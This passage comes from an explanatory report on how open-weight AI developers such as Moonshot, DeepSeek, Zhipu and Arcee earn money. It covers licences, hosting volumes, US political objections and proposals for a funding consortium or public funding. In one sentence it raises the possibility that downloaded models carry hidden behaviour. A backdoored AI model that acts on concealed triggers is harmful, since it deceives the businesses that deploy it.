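M3's limit covers more companies than K3's. A bank could build K3 into its own app without owing Moonshot anything, but it would have to ask MiniMax before using M3. Both developers give up some of the adoption that free weights bring in exchange for a chance to bargain with the largest users. Lambert points out that much of this kind of licence is untested in court.

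DeepSeek has not followed them and uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model. Zhipu used the same licence for GLM-5.2, but for GLM-5.3, released in August, it required companies with more than $10 billion in revenue to undergo a security review.

### Closed models, custom versions and higher prices

A laboratory can avoid competition from other hosts by withholding the weights of its best model. Alibaba has tried this by offering the most advanced versions of Qwen only on its own cloud. In November 2026 it launched another flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba can do this more easily than a start-up because it has a large cloud business and many customers.

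Moonshot's experience suggests the opposite. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones. According to Interconnected, hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its open models were cheap and good at coding. Moonshot now sells a new model exclusively for a short time before releasing it. It made some sales of K3 in the eleven days before other companies could host the model, but a shortage of computing capacity limited its earnings.

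Selling customised versions is steadier work. Zhipu earned most of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' machines, and one of its projects is a national AI platform for Malaysia. A hospital or ministry that can't send its data outside pays for installation, adaptation and support, which a free copy of the weights doesn't provide. Prime Intellect earns money from similar services. But each contract needs people, and a laboratory with 300 staff can't spare many of them from research.

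The simplest response is to charge more. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, more than three times the $4.40 Zhipu charged for GLM-5.2 in July but much less than the $50 Anthropic charged for Fable. DeepSeek V4 cost 87 cents in July, but in August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. According to Mozilla, this was the first list-price increase by an open-model developer. Higher prices help fund training, but they also give other hosts more reason to undercut a laboratory whose licence has no revenue clause.

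### The size of the market

Lambert (2026) tried to measure the business of hosting open models in *How big is the open model economy today?* and calls the available figures "incredibly imprecise". Cloud companies such as Amazon don't report open and closed models separately, so Lambert follows three hosting start-ups, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI. Their volumes have grown almost exponentially. Fireworks announced in early November that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models alone, over twice as many as in the summer. Lambert expects Fireworks' total to be well above 100 trillion tokens a day.

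Token volume is a poor guide to revenue because prices differ so much. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $90 million a day. To earn as much from 100 trillion tokens a day, Fireworks would have to charge an average of 90 cents per million. DeepSeek V4's output tokens cost less than that in July, and most of the tokens that agents use are input, which is usually several times cheaper. Fireworks almost certainly earns much less than Anthropic.

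The developers' own revenue gives a firmer comparison. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the two largest Chinese start-ups, were together earning about $2 billion a year by September. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in six months, so the two had about 6 percent of its revenue on an annual basis, although their best models were only a few months behind. Their low prices explain part of the gap. Another part is money earned by companies that host open models or saved by companies that use them, and none of that pays for the developers' next training run.

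### American customers and the House committees

American businesses have quickly adopted Chinese models. DoorDash's chief technology officer wrote in July that the delivery company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese.

On November 20 the Republican chairs of two US House committees objected to American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). In their report, the chairs acknowledged that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. But they called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,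 and building up American open models.

Businesses that run Chinese weights on American machines don't have to send any data to China, which addresses a common worry. But the models could still have hidden behaviour, and businesses would still depend on a supplier that could stop releasing new versions. The chairs' recommendation to support American models could help Arcee, Reflection AI and Poolside, whose main advantage over the Chinese laboratories is where they are based.

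Moonshot's new licence makes it easier for Washington to restrict the use of its models. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government ban the use of weights that anyone can download, because downloading them could count as receiving information. But a contract to share revenue is plainly a transaction, and the Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from rival countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist. Moonshot could therefore lose its American hosts because of the revenue-sharing clause, which was meant to make K3 profitable.

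### Whether they can keep going

Good evidence from 2026 supports the view that open models can keep pace. A company with about 300 employees built a model so strong that only two closed laboratories had clearly better ones, and investors offered it more money than it had asked for. DeepSeek raised more money in October than in all its previous history. The two companies reached a billion dollars in annual revenue within weeks of each other.

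Lambert is less hopeful and has forecast that open-weight laboratories will run short of money or keep their best models closed. The leading Chinese laboratories have not run short of money. But *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) describes open-weight AI as a hard way to make money, and the companies' valuations are high relative to their revenue. At $50 billion, Moonshot would be worth about 50 times its annual revenue in August. Zhipu's market value of $66 billion in September was more than 600 times its 2025 revenue, although its sales have probably grown a lot since. Such companies can keep training models only while investors expect rapid growth, and a single weak model could change investors' minds.

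The second part of the forecast is already coming true in a milder form. Alibaba has kept its best model closed, Moonshot has delayed releasing its weights and charged the hosts, and MiniMax has required large customers to ask for permission. But MiniMax has also moved back towards openness by giving M3 a looser licence than M2.7.

DeepSeek is the most likely of the four to keep releasing its best models on generous terms. Its founder controls it, pays for much of it himself and has seldom seemed in a hurry to make money. Its new state-backed investors may also value the influence that comes from having the world build on a Chinese model, but they could equally decide that their best models are too valuable to give away. Start-ups such as Arcee have no such patron, so the hosting calculation matters much more to them. A company that has spent half its capital on one model needs paying customers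 before it can train another.

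## The proposed consortium: plans to share the cost of open models

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Arcee each pay for a whole model and then let other companies use it. Nathan Lambert thinks the companies that rely on such models will eventually have to share the cost. He argued this in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, published in Interconnects in April 2026, shortly before he left Ai2. In the subtitle, he admits that he hates consortia too. He had been talking to Percy Liang, a Stanford professor who leads Marin, another project that builds fully open models.

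### Lambert's argument

Lambert expects that a model strong enough to matter will cost billions of dollars, and thinks rising costs have already begun to push non-profits out of frontier work.

Rising costs should reduce the number of companies that give away their best models. A laboratory with a strong model can usually earn more by selling access to it, and Lambert expects investors to punish those that don't. He thought Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu would run into trouble first. Other companies, such as Arcee, Thinking Machines Lab, OpenAI and Google, would still release smaller models for narrower tasks, so the open models in short supply would be those near the frontier.

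Lambert considers Nvidia the best-placed sponsor in the near term, but he thinks it could pull back if its models compete too well with those of its largest customers, if it loses chip sales and the spare cash they bring, or if it builds a model so good that it decides not to share it. He did not foresee the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive in November.

A growing number of companies depend on open models. Their need would grow sharply if closed laboratories stopped selling access to their best models, for example if Anthropic never made Mythos generally available. Few of these companies could afford to train a replacement alone, but Lambert thinks many would pay a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if enough of them joined. In return, they would get some influence over the design, such as the model's size, and could start building tools for it before everyone else. He calls a consortium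 "the only long-term stable path to well-funded, near-frontier open models".

Lambert's own instinct is that such a consortium would fail, because training a model takes intense focus. Every part of the work has to fit with the others, and a team does better when it pursues its own needs than when it tries to please every possible user. He still thinks economic pressure will eventually outweigh these problems. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a shared need doesn't guarantee that people will pay to meet it. OpenSSL's users all needed someone to check its code, but very few paid for that work until the Heartbleed bug was found.

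Events since April support Lambert only in part. Moonshot and DeepSeek have raised billions of dollars instead of running short, and Meta, Amazon, Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI all announced strong open-weight models between October and early December. According to Lambert, American open-weight models used to trail the closed leaders by eight or nine months and Chinese ones by four to six, but Amazon's Ergo cut the American gap to about six. He had expected some of these releases, though, and wrote that the pressure would take years to become obvious. The newer licences fit his argument better. Moonshot, Meta and Amazon all now want some kind of separate deal with companies that earn a lot from their models, which suggests that giving the weights away no longer pays well enough.

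### Why each company would rather let the others pay

Suppose a model and the experiments behind it cost $1 billion, and ten companies would each gain $150 million from having it. Together they would gain $1.5 billion, so the model is worth training. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $100 million and comes out $50 million ahead.

But anyone can download the finished model, so a company that stays out also gains $150 million and pays nothing. The table shows what happens as companies drop out.

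| Companies paying | Each one's share | Net gain for a company that pays | Net gain for a company that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | $50 million | |
| 9 | $111 million | $39 million | $150 million |
| 8 | $125 million | $25 million | $150 million |
| 7 | $143 million | $7 million | $150 million |
| 6 | $167 million | loss of $17 million | $0, because nobody trains the model |

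A company in a group of ten can triple its net gain by leaving, as long as the other nine carry on. Leaving a group of nine or eight is even more profitable. In a group of seven, each member knows that the project would collapse without it, so it has a reason to stay, but it gains only $7 million by doing so. All ten companies would rather be among the three that stay out, so they may all wait for others to join, and nobody pays.

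A real consortium would face more difficulty than the one in this example. Companies don't know exactly what a model would be worth to them, and a company that expects to be asked for money has a reason to understate that value.

### What could hold the members together

A consortium could ask for pledges that bind only if enough companies sign, as many crowdfunding sites do. If all ten companies must sign, each chooses between gaining $50 million and gaining nothing, so each should sign. But the rule is hard to make believable, because if one company refuses, the other nine would still gain $39 million each by going ahead. A company may refuse because it expects them to do so.

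Members could also get something that outsiders don't, such as the early access and influence over design that Lambert suggests. A company that expects the others to go ahead anyway should join if:

value of members' privileges > total cost ÷ number of members

In a group of ten, those privileges have to be worth more than $100 million to each company. Suppose the model is useful for six months, until a better one replaces it, and is worth $25 million a month to each company. Early access would then have to last more than four months. By the time the public got the model, more than two-thirds of its useful life would be over, and it would hardly count as open.

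With fifty members, each one's share of the cost falls to $20 million. If each still gains $150 million from the model, a little over three weeks of early access is enough to cover that share. Moonshot already keeps its new models to itself for up to about two weeks, so this delay would not be far from current practice. Of the two shares Lambert suggests, a fiftieth is therefore much more workable than a tenth, if fifty companies need the model that much.

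However, having fifty members makes the design harder. A bank may want a small model that runs on its own machines, while a cloud company may want the largest one it can sell. Each new member has less influence than the last, so this privilege loses value as the group grows. A larger group also raises again Lambert's worry about trying to serve everyone.

Readers commenting on the essay objected that some members would also be rivals. One expected each member to rush to build private improvements on the shared model. Another thought laboratories would keep their best training methods to themselves, and a third thought the consortium would have to settle who owns the ideas its members pool.

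Intel and AMD are rivals, but both write code for Linux, which they can do without revealing how they design their chips. AI laboratories would find it harder to help train a shared model without revealing the methods they compete on.

The objection is weaker if the members are companies that only use AI, such as a delivery company or a hospital group, because they don't compete over training methods. But these companies have few people who could train a model, so the consortium would have to recruit its own team in the same job market where Ai2 lost ten people. In the existing Nemotron Coalition, by contrast, members contribute skills and data while Nvidia supplies the compute. Lambert sees it as one rich company's attempt to get a consortium started.

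### Other plans and their money

Several other groups have proposed ways to pay for open models. The table shows how far each had got by early December 2026.

| Plan | Money sought | Money committed | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert's consortium (April 2026) | A tenth or a fiftieth of the cost from each member | None | An essay |
| ATOM Project (August 2025) | At least $100 million for GPUs, by Lambert's estimate | None, because it does not collect money | Signatures and a report on how people use open models |
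| Current AI (early 2025) | $2.5 billion over five years | More than $400 million | Spending had just begun in July 2026 |
| Open Forum for AI's call for American open models (September 2026) | No figure in the announcement | None | A statement |

Lambert also launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025 with the Interconnects essay *Towards American Truly Open Models*, which argued that the United States was losing its place in AI research. Adaptations of Meta's Llama had fallen from nearly half of new language models on Hugging Face in autumn 2024 to 15 percent, while those of Alibaba's Qwen had passed 40 percent. At least five Chinese laboratories were releasing models as good as the best open American model.

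Lambert asked for at least one American laboratory with 10,000 or more leading GPUs and a team of fifty to a few hundred people. The laboratory should deliver frontier open models within six to twelve months. He wanted the money to go to a few large projects because he thought many small ones would never have enough compute in one place. The ATOM Project now asks for several such laboratories.

Lambert estimated that access to 10,000 GPUs would cost at least $100 million, according to Slashdot. At the hourly prices Denain and Wu assumed, $100 million would rent that many GPUs for roughly five to nine months, about long enough for one attempt, with nothing left for salaries.

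It's FOSS's *Can America Catch Up?* names prominent supporters, including OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and the head of Hugging Face, Clement Delangue. But Lambert described ATOM as a community movement, and said he was neither raising funds nor starting an organisation. ATOM's main product since then has been *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures how widely people use open models and was written to guide investment in them. Strong American open models arrived a couple of months after Lambert's twelve months ended, and the companies that made them each paid for their own.

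### Public money

Governments can solve the free-riding problem within their own borders, because taxpayers can't opt out. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the 2025 paper *If open source is to win, it must go public*, makes the fullest case for using this power. It argues that most people can make little use of published weights because they lack the machines and staff to run a large model, and that companies rarely share the feedback they collect from users.

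Tan and colleagues therefore want public money to pay for data, post-training and running the models, as well as pretraining. Public institutions would host the models, and companies would make commitments about openness and safety. The money would fund the kind of service that BLOOM and Prelude lacked.

Tan and colleagues also compare open models to lighthouses. Every passing ship can use the light, and shipowners have paid for it through compulsory charges known as light dues. The revenue-sharing licences of 2026 work in a similar way, except that the company that trained the model collects the money. Tan and colleagues write that access to AI may depend on who collects it.

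Countries can still free-ride on one another, though. Switzerland paid for Apertus, and AI Singapore could adapt it without contributing to the cost. When countries each pay for their own model, the problem is instead that they divide the available compute. Tan and colleagues list separate publicly supported models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian, and conclude that Europe spread its compute so thinly that no project had enough for a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM is partly an attempt to pool that compute.

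Current AI, a non-profit that Tan lists as an affiliation, is the best funded of these plans. It started at France's AI Action Summit in early 2025 with €100 million from the French government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, names the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce as other backers. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, who used to run Mozilla's AI strategy, wants a "public option" that anyone can use for free, like the World Wide Web. She stresses that the backers are funders who do not expect a return. Current AI also hopes to serve people whose languages today's AI handles badly.

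By July 2026, Current AI had commitments of $400 million, which is about a sixth of its $2.5 billion target and more than two and a half times Ai2's five-year OMAI grant. If it reaches the target, it will have $500 million a year over five years. If it spent all of that on compute and put 18 percent into the final training run, the share in Ai2's internal estimate, it could pay for one $90 million run a year, about the size of the one behind the largest Llama 3.1. The same annual budget would probably also cover a model like Kimi K3, including experiments. But Current AI has promised to do more than train models, so only part of the money could go to training.

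DeepMind gave its support even though Google sells access to closed models. It may not see a free public service for neglected languages as a rival, or it may value the goodwill. We can infer little from the gift about whether DeepMind would help pay for an open model that competed directly with Gemini.

### Support without money

Many more organisations have voiced support for open models. On July 24, 2026, 32 technology companies and industry groups asked American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models too early, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and the Linux Foundation were among them. They accepted that nobody can recall weights after release, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need strong models too, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points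 of failure.

More than 270 organisations had signed the letter by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). If each had pledged $1 million, together they could have covered the roughly $250 million cost of a final training run of 10^26 operations. Signing was free, though, so the number of signatures is very little evidence of how many organisations would pay for open models, even if they would like them to exist.

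In September the Open Source Initiative backed a similar call from the Open Forum for AI, a group of universities and non-profits led by Carnegie Mellon University. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) calls for more investment in American open models and for new partnerships between industry, universities and government. It does not propose an amount or identify who should pay.

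### Marin and Trillium Labs

Liang's Marin project has already produced models. It trained the first, which has 8 billion weights, on chips that Google lends to researchers, and released it in May 2025. Marin posts its experiments publicly as they happen, so other laboratories can also learn from the failures. In an October lecture, Lambert listed Marin among the fully open projects, along with Pythia, Olmo and Hugging Face's SmolLM, and named its partner as Open Athena, a non-profit that works with universities.

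Marin therefore depends on borrowed compute, as EleutherAI did. An 8-billion-parameter model is useful for research but far smaller than the near-frontier models that Lambert wants a consortium to fund.

Trillium Labs is newer. Lambert launched the non-profit in October 2026 and runs it as executive director. When he left Ai2, he wrote in Interconnects that he wanted to make the open ecosystem "better coordinated and more useful". He describes Trillium's purpose in Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience* as building "the open science of frontier AI". In May, before the launch, Trillium's Hugging Face page had one team member and no models.

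Lambert's thinking has changed since April. In his November essay on Huang's resignation, he wrote that the only lasting protection for open models was to build up one American developer that was truly at the frontier. He no longer mentioned a consortium, and he looked for allies among the heads of the largest companies, naming Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Seventeen days later, Amazon released Ergo, which it had developed on its own.
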